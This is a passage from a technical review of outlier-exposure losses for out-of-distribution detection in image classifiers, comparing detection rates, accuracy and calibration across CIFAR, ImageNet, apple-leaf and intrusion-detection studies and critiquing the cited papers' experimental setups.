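OpenImages and Tiny Images both cover a huge range of subjects, and OpenImages was slightly harder for the ordinary network to detect. After outlier training, OpenImages became almost trivial to detect, while Tiny Images stayed hard. CIFAR's photographs come from Tiny Images, so both were collected and shrunk in the same way, unlike OpenImages. The networks may have learned partly to recognise the effects of that process. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the collections could differ in other ways, such as how the photographs are framed.

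A simple check is to pass held-out task images through the outliers' processing, with the same file format, resizing method and colour scaling. If the network starts rejecting them, it is probably reacting to the processing. The fix is to process task images and outliers with identical code, starting from similar originals where possible.

A narrow source of outliers produces the same signs even when outliers and task images are processed the same way. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with only house numbers as outliers, the reject probability separated house numbers from task images with an AUROC of 100%. Its average AUROC on the six other test sets was 66.6%, below the 77.5% of an ordinary network. Scoring the same network by its largest known-class probability instead brought the average back to 77.4%, so the outlier training had improved only the ability to reject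 house numbers.

### Lower confidence and lost classes

Confidence can drop on held-out task images, as in the earlier truck example. If it drops for every class, not just those that overlap with the outliers, the effective $\lambda$ may be larger than intended, and the averaging code is the first thing to check. A control run with $\lambda=0$ on the same schedule shows how much of the drop comes from training on the outliers.

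If accuracy falls for only a few classes, the outliers may contain examples of those classes. The most useful check is to sort the training outliers by loss and look at the hundred highest. The network still scores these as in-distribution, and some may in fact belong to a known class, such as trucks. Hendrycks and colleagues tried giving difficult outliers more weight, which helped with the hardest anomalies but made noise slightly harder to detect. This is riskier when the outliers are contaminated, because the mislabelled trucks would get the most weight.

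Outliers that look like a known class do the most harm when that class is rare. Suppose one outlier in a thousand looks just like a known class, and $\lambda=1$. If the class makes up 5% of the labelled data, the ideal reject probability for its images is only about 2%. If it makes up 0.05%, these outliers outweigh the labelled examples two to one, and the reject probability is 67%. The classifier would then reject almost every image of that class. If the test data had the same proportions, overall accuracy would drop by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the loss would be noticeable only in per-class accuracy.

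Uniform targets do similar damage, since with 100 classes the top probability for the rare class would fall to about 0.34. For imbalanced data, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training outliers toward the class frequencies instead of equal probabilities, though they found equal probabilities good enough on their own datasets. The network then doesn't have to raise the logits of rare classes on every outlier, but this doesn't help a rare class whose images are among the outliers. Removing those images helps, and so does a smaller $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the reject probability in the example falls to 17%.

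### Energies outside their bounds

With the energy-margin loss, the developer should plot the energies of familiar inputs and outliers against the two bounds after each epoch. If most familiar inputs stay above $m_{in}$ while accuracy falls, the bound is probably too low. If both penalties are zero from the first batch, the bounds may be in the wrong order or too easy to satisfy.

Library defaults can cause trouble. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy* sets both energy bounds to −1 and the weight to 1, whereas Liu and colleagues used −23, −5 and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. With equal bounds, the loss doesn't require any gap between the energies of familiar inputs and outliers. For classification, the code also averages the penalties over the whole batch, not within each group, so with 128 labelled images and 256 outliers the outlier penalty counts twice as much as the familiar one. With bounds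 of −23 and −5, this extra weight would move the ideal energy of an input that is equally likely under both groups from −14 to −11.

The library's version for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, contains what looks like a misplaced bracket. It subtracts the logits from $m_{out}$ and then takes the energy, but it should subtract the energy of the logits from $m_{out}$. For an outlier pixel with logits (20, −10, 0) and $m_{out} = -5$, the correct penalty is 225. The code gives 0, so training would leave that pixel's energy at −20.

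## Detection and accuracy under matched training

Most comparisons between outlier losses change several things at once. For example, when Liu and colleagues compared the energy-margin loss with uniform targets, they also used a different detection score for each network. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to change only the loss. They trained the same network with uniform targets, with a reject class and with a separate in-or-out output, using the same schedule and augmentations and a loss weight of 1. They did not use the test outliers for tuning. The exception was the energy-margin loss, which they used to fine-tune an ordinary classifier for ten epochs instead of training from scratch.

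### Five settings

Four of the settings pair CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with OpenImages or 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers. For Tiny Images, Bitterwolf and colleagues reused earlier researchers' published ordinary, uniform-target and energy-trained networks, and trained only the other two kinds themselves. The fifth setting is Restricted ImageNet, which merges many ImageNet classes into nine broad animal classes, such as "dog" for every breed. The remaining ImageNet classes are the outliers.

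The table gives FPR95 averaged over each setting's test sets. The score $s_1$ is the estimated probability that an input is in-distribution, $s_2$ is that probability times the top class probability, and $s_3$ is the score that uniform targets ideally produce.

| Training, score | CIFAR-10, OpenImages | CIFAR-100, OpenImages | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | Restricted ImageNet | Mean |
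|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.01% | 67.57% | 64.62% | 82.26% | 36.71% | 60.83% |
| Uniform targets, $s_3$ | 15.20% | 35.03% | 8.27% | 34.89% | 4.26% | 19.53% |
| Reject class, $s_1$ | 18.83% | 31.14% | 7.47% | 34.79% | 4.22% | 19.29% |
| Reject class, $s_2$ | 16.52% | 33.32% | 7.42% | 35.86% | 4.77% | 19.58% |
| Reject class, $s_3$ | 16.63% | 33.36% | 7.49% | 35.91% | 4.73% | 19.62% |
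| In-or-out output, $s_1$ | 19.56% | 31.86% | 7.56% | 32.74% | 2.73% | 18.89% |
| In-or-out output, $s_2$ | 16.00% | 33.01% | 7.47% | 32.71% | 2.55% | 18.35% |
| Energy margin | 18.59% | 35.91% | 9.01% | 32.95% | – | – |

Training on outliers lowered the five-setting mean by about two thirds with every loss, and the means for the different losses and scores are within 1.3 points of each other. Over the four CIFAR settings alone, the energy-margin loss averages 24.1%, uniform targets 23.3%, and the in-or-out output with $s_2$ 22.3%.

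The in-or-out output has the lowest mean FPR95, but its lead is not robust. On Restricted ImageNet, the lead comes entirely from the flower photographs, where FPR95 was 12.3% with $s_2$ and 21.1% with uniform targets. Both networks accepted fewer than 1% of the outliers on cars, aircraft and noise. Uniform targets had a slightly higher AUROC in the same setting (98.8% against 98.5%).

Changing the outliers mattered much more than changing the loss. A CIFAR-10 network trained with uniform targets had an FPR95 of 54.1% on CIFAR-100 images when the outliers came from OpenImages, and 26.1% when they came from Tiny Images. Augmentation also differed between the two experiments, but it can't explain the gap, because the ordinary network did slightly worse in the Tiny Images experiment. The likely reason is that CIFAR's photographs came from Tiny Images.

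They also retested ATOM, Chen and colleagues' method, which adds selected and adversarially altered outliers to a reject class. Its large advantage over outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 nearly disappeared, with an FPR95 of 34.6% for ATOM and 34.9% for outlier exposure. The test sets may be part of the reason, since on CIFAR-10 images, the nearest test set, ATOM accepted 89.8% of the outliers and outlier exposure accepted 79.8%. This retest isn't matched either, because the ATOM network had a different architecture.

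### In-distribution accuracy

The same networks had the following accuracy on their own classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, OpenImages | CIFAR-100, OpenImages | CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.16% | 77.16% | 94.84% | 75.96% | 96.34% |
| Uniform targets | 95.06% | 77.19% | 95.74% | 76.73% | 97.10% |
| Reject class | 95.21% | 77.61% | 95.63% | 75.82% | 97.50% |
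| In-or-out output | 95.28% | 77.35% | 96.08% | 76.52% | 97.59% |
| Energy margin | 94.13% | 73.47% | 95.22% | 75.70% | – |

In Bitterwolf and colleagues' results with OpenImages, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.10 points lower with uniform targets than with ordinary training, and 1.03 points lower with the energy-margin loss. These results contradict the paper's text, which claims that every outlier method classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than ordinary training.

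The small gains with OpenImages aren't convincing either. Across five random seeds on CIFAR-100, the reject class averaged 77.30%, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, which reduced its lead over ordinary training from 0.45 points to 0.14. Uniform targets averaged 77.13% and the in-or-out output 77.11%. Ordinary training was run only once, but an effect this small could easily be chance.

The gains in two other settings look more real, though they come from single runs. With Tiny Images, the three losses trained from scratch raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points. On Restricted ImageNet, the in-or-out output cut the error rate by about a third, from 3.66% to 2.41%. Bitterwolf and colleagues think the extra images help the network learn better features. That would fit the weaker effect with OpenImages, because those networks had stronger augmentation, which may already have provided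 some of the same benefit.

The energy-trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 77.16% to 73.47%, and its detection was no better than with uniform targets. The drop can't be attributed to the loss alone, because this network was fine-tuned and the others weren't. The energy bounds or learning rate may also have suited the original data better than OpenImages. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, fine-tuned with Tiny Images, reached 75.70%, only 0.26 points below the ordinary one. Fine-tuning the ordinary classifier for the same ten epochs without the energy penalties would have shown how much of the drop came from the schedule.

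Accuracy differed far more when labels were scarce. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels for only every tenth CIFAR image and used OpenImages as outliers. The classifier trained with uniform targets reached 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on CIFAR-100, while the in-or-out network reached 86.7% and 51.7%. Only the in-or-out network could also train on the unlabelled 90%. The experiment didn't include an ordinary classifier trained on the same few labels, so it can't separate the benefit of the extra images from any harm done by the uniform targets.

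### Differences larger than the noise

The five-seed runs also allow a fairer comparison of detection. The next table gives the mean FPR95 (standard deviation in brackets) with OpenImages as the outliers.

| Training, score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform targets, $s_3$ | 15.5% (0.3) | 35.2% (0.8) |
| Reject class, $s_1$ | 19.2% (0.3) | 31.1% (0.4) |
| Reject class, $s_2$ | 16.0% (0.6) | 35.5% (2.1) |
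| In-or-out output, $s_1$ | 20.5% (0.5) | 32.2% (0.2) |
| In-or-out output, $s_2$ | 16.3% (0.4) | 33.1% (0.6) |

Uniform targets and a reject class with $s_2$ differ by less than half a point on both datasets, which is within the noise. The in-or-out output with $s_2$ is 0.8 points worse than uniform targets on CIFAR-10 but 2.0 points better on CIFAR-100, and chance would not readily explain either difference.

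Changing the score made a bigger difference than changing the loss. With the same trained reject-class networks, switching from $s_1$ to $s_2$ lowers FPR95 by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and raises it by 4.4 points on CIFAR-100. A comparison between a reject class scored with $s_1$ and outlier exposure therefore partly reflects the choice of score.

### Near outliers and house numbers

The results on individual test sets help explain the reversal. They are again means over five seeds, except for the ordinary and energy-trained networks, which Bitterwolf and colleagues trained once.

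| Training, score | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 network, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4% | 47.9% | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| Uniform targets, $s_3$ | 54.4% | 11.4% | 83.5% | 45.3% |
| Reject class, $s_1$ | 73.0% | 3.9% | 93.9% | 11.9% |
| Reject class, $s_2$ | 55.4% | 8.5% | 83.4% | 40.1% |
| In-or-out output, $s_1$ | 77.2% | 5.3% | 95.1% | 13.4% |
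| In-or-out output, $s_2$ | 57.1% | 8.8% | 83.3% | 35.9% |
| Energy margin | 65.6% | 10.4% | 92.8% | 39.5% |

On house numbers, $s_1$ is clearly the best score. On images from the other CIFAR dataset, it does worse than an ordinary classifier never trained on outliers. Energy, which ideally gives the same ranking as $s_1$, has the same weakness. A CIFAR-100 photograph resembles a CIFAR-10 photograph much more than it resembles anything in OpenImages, so the network estimates a high probability that it is in-distribution. The classifier's uncertainty about the image's class, which $s_1$ leaves out, is then the more useful signal.

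The same uncertainty makes $s_2$ worse at rejecting house numbers. Many CIFAR-100 images have an ambiguous class and therefore a low $s_2$, so the threshold must be low enough to accept 95% of them. If the threshold is 0.3, a house number with a 0.4 probability of being in-distribution and a top class probability of 0.9 scores 0.36 and is accepted, although a threshold of 0.9 on $s_1$ would reject it. CIFAR-10 images are less ambiguous, and on that dataset $s_2$ is only a few points worse than $s_1$.

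An average over test sets depends on which ones it includes. On CIFAR-100, $s_1$ has the better overall average largely because of house numbers and two kinds of artificial noise. Averaged over the three sets of ordinary photographs (classrooms, CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images), the reject class has an FPR95 of 58.2% with $s_1$ and 53.5% with $s_2$, and uniform targets also have 53.5%.

With less closely matched outliers, none of the outlier-trained networks beat the ordinary one at separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Tiny Images, a better match, helped only slightly: FPR95 was 79.8% for uniform targets and 79.5% for the reject class with $s_2$, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training. Tiny Images helped the CIFAR-10 network much more, and the choice of score no longer made much difference. The reject class accepted 24.8% of CIFAR-100 images with $s_1$ and 24.1% with $s_2$.

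### House numbers as the training outliers

The earlier example of a reject class trained only on house numbers comes from a larger experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who also tested CIFAR-10, uniform targets and the in-or-out output. The table gives FPR95 on other outliers.

| Training, score | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, uniform noise only | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, uniform noise only |
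|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform targets, $s_3$ | 63.7% | 92.0% | 73.9% | 99.5% |
| Reject class, $s_1$ | 54.3% | 100.0% | 77.2% | 100.0% |
| Reject class, $s_2$ | 63.0% | 98.5% | 74.5% | 98.5% |
| In-or-out output, $s_1$ | 73.0% | 100.0% | 82.1% | 100.0% |
| In-or-out output, $s_2$ | 46.3% | 0.0% | 78.7% | 100.0% |

The paper's row for ordinary training appears to come from the Tiny Images experiment, with the figures under the wrong test sets. Matching them to the right test sets gives means of about 66% for CIFAR-10 and 82% for CIFAR-100, so most of these networks did only modestly better than ordinary training, and one did worse. Accuracy didn't improve. On CIFAR-10 it was 94.5% to 94.8%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training.

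The in-or-out output with $s_2$ appears to perform best on CIFAR-10, but about three quarters of its lead over uniform targets comes from the uniform-noise test set. On CIFAR-100 the same method accepted all the noise. Neither loss trained the network on anything like noise, so whether the network rejects it may depend on little more than the random seed. A single such test set can move a seven-set average by 14 points.

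Bitterwolf and colleagues cite this experiment in recommending $s_2$, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, $s_2$ clearly helped for the in-or-out output. For the reject class, it improved the mean AUROC from 83.6% to 89.6% but worsened FPR95 from 54.3% to 63.0%.

### OpenOOD

In a more recent matched comparison, Wan and colleagues followed the OpenOOD protocol and trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with either uniform targets or an extra outlier class. They report the mean and standard deviation over several runs but don't say how many. The first two rows of each group give FPR95.

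| Test | Ordinary | Uniform targets | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2% (3.9) | 19.8% (1.0) | 22.6% (0.9) |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7% (1.8) | 13.1% (0.5) | 14.4% (1.2) |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 95.1% (0.3) | 94.6% (0.3) | 93.8% (0.3) |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8% (0.3) | 30.7% (0.1) | 30.5% (0.5) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7% (1.1) | 54.8% (2.8) | 51.1% (3.1) |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 77.3% (0.1) | 76.8% (0.4) | 76.0% (0.2) |
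| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% (0.4) | 52.6% (0.5) | 51.6% (0.5) |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4% (0.4) | 35.2% (0.6) | 34.3% (1.5) |
| ImageNet-200, accuracy | 86.4% (0.1) | 85.8% (0.1) | 86.3% (0.1) |

Uniform targets probably detect near outliers better than a reject class on CIFAR-10, where the gap is about three standard deviations. They also keep more accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, the reject class keeps half a point more accuracy, which is several times the spread between runs. Most other differences between the two losses are too small to interpret.

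Another experiment by Wan and colleagues helps gauge the noise. They gave the outliers hard random labels, which presumably means the target was one known class picked at random. If training redraws that class at every step, the average gradient is the same as with uniform targets. Yet FPR95 on the far outliers for CIFAR-100 was 51.2% with random labels and 54.8% with uniform targets. This 3.6-point gap is about as large as the one between uniform targets and the reject class on the same test.

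The near results for CIFAR-100 seem to contradict Bitterwolf and colleagues, whose outlier-trained CIFAR-100 networks detected CIFAR-10 images little or no better than ordinarily trained networks did. The benchmark's design could explain the discrepancy. Its near test sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and its auxiliary outliers come from Tiny ImageNet-597, which shares no classes with the test sets. If FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images had stayed at 55%, an average of 30.7% would require about 6% on Tiny ImageNet. A network could reach that partly by learning what Tiny ImageNet pictures look like, whatever their subject.

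Outliers helped less on ImageNet-200. They came from the other 800 classes of the standard ImageNet set and lowered FPR95 by only two or three points on near test sets and by about one point or less on far ones. On Restricted ImageNet, outliers from the same larger dataset had lowered it from 37% to about 4%. The known classes there were nine broad groups of animals, and the test sets were flowers, cars, aircraft and noise, so the boundary was much easier to learn.

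### ImageNet classes as known, auxiliary and unseen

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) introduces three tasks that measure how much worse a network does on new outlier classes than on the ones it trained on. OpenOOD doesn't measure this difference. Each task has known classes, outlier classes that appear in both training and the test, and unseen classes that appear only in the test.

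| Task | Known | Training outliers | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 dog breeds | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| 2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

One study compared ordinary training against training with a reject class and training with the entropic open-set loss. Both outlier losses worked well on the outlier classes used in training but less well on unseen ones.

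The comparison between the two outlier losses has a hidden difference in how heavily they weight outliers. Palechor and colleagues weighted the reject-class loss so that each output counted equally. In the first task, all 69,680 outlier images together therefore counted as much as one dog breed, giving a $\lambda$ of 1/116, or 0.009. The entropic loss gave every image the same weight, so with 116,218 labelled images $\lambda$ was 0.60, about 70 times larger. The ratio is 33 in the second task and 96 in the third.

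In the ideal solution, $\lambda$ acts as an assumed number of outliers per familiar input. For an image equally likely to be a dog or an outlier from the training classes, the reject class would give a 0.9% probability of being an outlier, while the entropic loss would treat that probability as 37%. This mismatch matters more for near outliers, which don't clearly belong to either group. Palechor and colleagues leave tuning the entropic loss's weights to future work. Until someone runs both losses at the same $\lambda$, results on these tasks can't show which is better. Bisgin and colleagues also compare the two losses, but readers should check the weights used there before relying on the results.

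### Apple leaves

The largest differences between losses come from a much smaller dataset. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The training data were 8,527 photographs, plus 1,600 auxiliary outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, and the other columns give FPR95.

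| Training | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 94.2% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Uniform targets | 93.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy margin | 92.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Explicit OOD class | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Shah calls energy fine-tuning the best practical method and treats the OOD class as an upper bound because the OOD class uses labelled outliers. That is a weak reason. Uniform targets and the energy-margin loss used the same 1,600 images and also required knowing that they were outliers, so a developer who can use one of these methods can use the others.

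The extra class may not account for the whole improvement, because the networks differed in other ways. Shah trained the OOD-class network from the ImageNet weights but fine-tuned the other two from the apple-leaf classifier. The OOD-class network also had six separate yes-or-no outputs instead of a softmax, so each outlier trained all five leaf outputs toward "no" and the sixth toward "yes". Separate outputs helped even without outliers, and on flowers they beat uniform targets.

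The advantage of energy over uniform targets is easier to interpret because both networks started from the same classifier. The two networks used different scores, but scoring the original classifier with energy still left FPR95 on flowers at 99.6%, so the gain must have come mostly from the training. Shah set the two energy bounds to the classifier's median energies on validation leaves and outliers, which is a simple way to put them on the right scale.

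Shah doesn't report repeated runs. Each figure comes from the best configuration in a small search, and Shah doesn't say which data were used to choose it. The 63-point gap on flowers is unlikely to be chance alone, but uneven tuning could account for some of it. The accuracy differences are less certain. The rarest disease has only 237 test images, and the limited test set alone gives each balanced accuracy a standard error of about half a point. Energy's 1.1-point drop could therefore be noise.

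The baseline also needs checking. The results table gives ordinary training an AUROC of 0.415 on flowers, while the text gives 0.58 for what seems to be the same test. The two add up to almost 1, as they would if one calculation reversed the sign of the score. If the table has the wrong sign, its 100% FPR95 for flowers is also wrong, and the improvements over ordinary training are smaller than they appear.

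Training was also less stable than on the CIFAR datasets. When uniform targets were used with a large loss weight and a high learning rate, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for apple leaves as well. Shah couldn't get stable results when training with uniform targets from the start, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found this better than fine-tuning. With fewer than 10,000 labelled images, it is probably safer to begin with a trained classifier and a low learning rate.

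The near-perfect score of the OOD class may be due more to an easy test than to the method. All the familiar images are high-resolution photographs from orchards, and all the outliers come from other collections, so a network could separate them by background or image processing without using any features of the leaves. Shah lists other crops among the inputs an orchard system would encounter, but the tests don't include any. Photographs of pear leaves from the same camera would be a much better test.

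## Calibration and the ranking of the classifier's own errors

FPR95 and accuracy can both stay the same while a network's confidence becomes wrong. If a network assigns its answers a probability of 0.85 but gets 95% of them right, a clinic that sends every case below 0.9 to a specialist will send far too many. Training on outliers could plausibly cause this, because it deliberately lowers confidence and changes the same weights the network uses for classification. Apart from its effect on calibration, it could also make the classifier's own mistakes harder to find.

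### Confidence in the ideal solutions

Suppose a ten-class network receives an input that could only belong to one class, at a point where outliers are a tenth as dense as in-distribution inputs. With $\lambda=1$, $p(i|x)$ is 1/1.1, or 0.909, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it is 0.952. The ideal solutions derived earlier give that class the following probability:

| Training | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ |
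|---|---|---|
| Uniform targets | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| Reject class, output as it stands | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| Reject class, renormalised | 1 | 1 |
| Energy margin | 1 | 1 |

Renormalising divides each known-class output by the sum of all $K$ known-class outputs, which cancels the factor $p(i|x)$ and leaves $p(k|x,i)$. A classifier trained with the energy-margin loss doesn't need this step, because its class probabilities are already $p(k|x,i)$ in Bitterwolf and colleagues' ideal solution.

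Every in-distribution input at this point belongs to the same class, so the correct confidence is 1 and uniform targets fall short by 0.082. In general, if $m$ is the true probability of the top class, they fall short by

$$(1-p(i|x))\left(m-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The shortfall grows with the overlap, and where outliers greatly outnumber task inputs, confidence drops almost to $1/K$.

### Calibration depends on which inputs count

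A confidence of 1 is correct only if the input is in-distribution. In a pool with equal numbers of task inputs and outliers, one in eleven inputs at this point is an outlier. If every answer to an outlier counts as an error, accuracy at this point is 0.909. The confidence from the unaltered reject-class output matches this accuracy, while the confidence is 0.009 too high with uniform targets and 0.091 too high with the energy margin. The energy-margin network is therefore the worst calibrated of the three on the mixture, although it was perfectly calibrated on the task.

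Outlier training can also improve a network's calibration on a mixture of task images and outliers while worsening it on task images alone. Suppose an ordinary network gives every task image a confidence of 0.95, gets 95% of them right, and gives every outlier 0.60. After outlier training, it classifies the same task images correctly, but gives every task image 0.85 and every outlier 0.15. Its calibration error on task images has risen from 0 to 0.10. On a test with equal numbers of task images and outliers, its calibration error has fallen from 0.30 to 0.125, but with one outlier for every ten task images, it has risen from 0.05 to 0.10. A claim that outlier training improves calibration therefore means little unless it includes the share of outliers in the test.

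### Outlier exposure with a tuned temperature

Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on a mixture. They held out 5,000 labelled training images (10,000 for Tiny ImageNet), trained a classifier on the rest, and fine-tuned a copy with uniform targets. They then divided each network's logits by a temperature $T$ chosen to maximize the likelihood of the held-out images' correct labels, a method called temperature scaling.

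According to the paper, half the test inputs were outliers, and every answer to an outlier counted as wrong. The table gives the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than the usual measure does.

| Classifier | Temperature only | Temperature, outlier exposure | Temperature, rescaling | Temperature, rescaling, outlier exposure |
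|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 14.4% | 8.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 11.9% | 6.9% |

Without rescaling, outlier exposure cut the calibration error by two fifths to four fifths. Both networks had a tuned temperature, so the improvement came from the outlier training. But the calibration appendix gives no separate figure for task images, so these results don't show whether calibration on those images got better or worse.

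Rescaling replaces each top probability $c$ with $(c-1/K)/(1-1/K)$, so that confidence can reach zero. In the ten-class example, it turns 0.918 into 0.909, exactly the accuracy on the mixture. It's less suitable for hard task inputs. If such an input has a true top probability of 0.5 and no outliers nearby, rescaling lowers its confidence too far, to 0.44. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the adjustment is tiny, and the results barely changed.

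The SVHN result is hard to reconcile with the stated test. A ten-class softmax gives every outlier a confidence of at least 0.1, so if half the inputs were outliers, the calibration error should be at least about 7%, but the table lists 4.8% without rescaling. The minimum would be about 4% with one outlier for every five task images, the ratio in the detection tests, so perhaps the calibration test used that ratio too. The paper also reports that training from scratch lowered the CIFAR-10 calibration error from 9.50% to 6.15%. These figures are probably a copying mistake, because they have the same digits as the FPR95 figures just before them.

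### Tying average confidence to accuracy

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to control confidence on the task during training. They first train the classifier normally and record its training accuracy, $A_{tr}$. They then fine-tune it with

$$L=L_{class}+\lambda_1\left(A_{tr}-\bar c\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{K}-\hat p_k(x')\right|$$

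where $\bar c$ is the average top probability on labelled images. The last term measures how far each outlier's prediction is from uniform, using absolute differences instead of cross-entropy.

Papadopoulos and colleagues added the terms one at a time. The false-alarm rates are again averages over eight outlier sets and ten runs, for a detector that catches 95% of outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, false alarms | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, false alarms | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
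|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.94% | 94.65% | 62.66% | 75.73% |
| Outlier term only | 8.87% | 92.72% | 26.75% | 71.29% |
| Both terms | 6.56% | 93.86% | 28.89% | 73.14% |

With the confidence term, the networks regained more than half of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 and about two fifths of it on CIFAR-100. I doubt that the term itself caused this. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose $\lambda_1$ between 0.03 and 0.09. If it is 0.09, training accuracy is 0.99 and average confidence has dropped to 0.90, the term pulls each image's confidence up with a force of 0.016, while the classification loss pulls the correct class's probability up with a force of at least 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tuned $\lambda_2$, so the weight on outliers may differ between rows.

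The term has two weaknesses as a way to calibrate a network. First, it constrains only the average confidence. If half the images have a confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.9, and the other half have the reverse, the penalty is zero while the calibration error is 0.10. Second, its target is accuracy on the training images, so a network that classifies nearly all of them correctly has a target close to 1, whatever its accuracy on new images. The main experiments measured detection and accuracy instead of calibration error, so they don't show how much either weakness matters.

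The outlier term has a drawback too, because it does very little to correct the most confident mistakes. Papadopoulos and colleagues prefer absolute differences because these pull all the class probabilities toward $1/K$ equally, but they don't pull equally on the logits, which the network produces. For the outlier with logits (10, 0, 0), the gradient on the first logit is only about 0.00018, compared with 0.67 for cross-entropy. The term still outperformed the published outlier exposure results, at 6.6% against 9.5% on CIFAR-10, but with 15 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 10.

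### Abstention without evidence on calibration

Santillana (2026) makes a more pessimistic claim in *VX-One*, a study of network intrusions. Santillana built a small network that first estimates whether a connection is an attack and then names the attack's family. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, Santillana removed one of the nine families from the training data (UNSW-NB15) and checked whether the network abstained on it, meaning that no family had a probability of 0.5 or more. Santillana then returned the missing family to training as outliers, with uniform targets and $\lambda=0.5$.

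Averaged over the nine families, abstention rose from 37.5% to 87.9%, and the share wrongly assigned to a known attack family fell from 55.0% to 9.2%. F1 on the known families fell by only 0.007 on average. When the outliers were known traffic with added noise, abstention was 35.4%, slightly below the original 37.5%. On another dataset, CIC-IDS2017, outlier training never made the network abstain, but the AUROC of its attack detector rose from 0.783 to 0.969.

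Santillana concludes that outlier exposure improves abstention or detection but not calibration, but the paper gives no calibration error for these runs. Its supporting figures come from an experiment without outliers, in which retraining on newer traffic raised AUROC from 0.560 to 0.800 and left calibration error at 0.55. In the outlier experiment, the median top probability on reconnaissance traffic, one of the removed families, fell from 0.658 to 0.272. If answers about that family count as errors, calibration on the mixture probably improved. The experiment is also weak evidence about new kinds of attack, because the outliers came from the same family used in the test.

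There is even less evidence on the other losses. The experiments described earlier with reject classes, the objectosphere loss and energy margins measured detection and accuracy, not calibration error on task inputs. The advantage of a renormalised reject class or an energy margin is therefore still a prediction from the ideal solutions. In practice, a reject class may change the features that the known classes use, and an energy bound set too low can strengthen a wrong answer, as we saw.

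The objectosphere loss could raise or lower confidence, because its uniform targets can lower it while its length penalty can raise it, even on ambiguous images. If an image has logits of (2, 0, 0) and its feature vector doubles in length, the logits can become (4, 0, 0), which raises the top probability from 0.79 to 0.96 without making the answer more likely to be right.

### Ranking the classifier's own mistakes

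A well-calibrated classifier can be useless for finding mistakes. If it gets 80% of its answers right and always gives a confidence of 0.8, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which answers to check. Misclassification detection measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, using only in-distribution inputs. Its AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

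Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that outlier exposure worsens the ranking of a classifier's errors. They trained three kinds of image network, using Hendrycks and colleagues' cleaned set of 300,000 images as outliers. The table below gives AUROC for detecting mistakes, averaged over three runs for the ordinary, uniform-target and OpenMix networks. OpenMix is their remedy, and "blends toward uniform" is one of the variants they tested.

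| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 84.9% | 88.5% | 86.2% |
| Uniform targets | 90.0% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 83.8% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Reject class | 91.2% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 85.5% | 88.1% | 86.8% |
| Blends toward uniform | 87.1% | 90.7% | 87.8% | 82.5% | 86.2% | 84.1% |
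| OpenMix | 92.1% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 89.1% | 87.5% |

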